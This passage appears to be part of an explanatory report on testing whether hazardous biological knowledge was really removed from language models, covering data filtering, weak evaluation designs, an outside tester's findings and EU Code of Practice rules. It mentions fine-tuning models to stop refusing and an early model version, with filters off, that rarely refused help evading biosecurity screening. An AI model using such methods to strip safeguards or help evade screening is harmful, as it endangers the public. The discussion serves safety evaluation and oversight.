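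OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss and reduced several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the reduction mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models performed about equally well in biology. This is a weak test, because the models differ in other ways and because halving the data should have little effect if memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies.

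Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents that had been filtered out, which they say might have produced further gains. They also call their estimates of added risk noisy, with some confidence intervals several percentage points wide. In their simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints, a floor effect that could hide real differences.

Most reports of filtering give far less detail. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that none of the model providers who reported filtering for safety had described their methods. OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering" among the steps applied to public datasets before training. A reader can't derive a prior from that phrase, let alone a detection limit.

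In a note on its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to tests for leftover knowledge.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), written by an outside tester, lists which versions of the model were tested, including one without any biological safeguards, and the date of each step. An early version with OpenAI's external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. These tests measured refusals rather than whether a capability had been removed, but they show why testers should specify the exact version when they report a negative result.

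### What the EU code requires

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), covers several parts of the model statement. Companies that sign it must use elicitation that at least matches what relevant malicious users could manage. They must test their safeguards under attack, for instance by fine-tuning, and choose safeguards that suit the way they release the model. They must also leave a safety margin in case a test failed to bring out everything the model can do.

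Signatories to the code send the EU's AI Office a report on how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days (at most 14 business days) after it first got access.

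According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act without following the code, and the European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code's standard for elicitation. The efforts it records include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce and counting a task as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. Results counted this way need a blank with the same number of attempts.

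The code's measures on evaluation and reporting don't require a blank, a detection limit or a positive control. A company could therefore follow them closely and still report "no hazardous knowledge found" without saying how much its test would have missed. But the code requires companies to justify their safety margins and to describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The AI Office could ask for a detection limit as part of the justification, and for a list of untested attacks as part of the description of those conditions.
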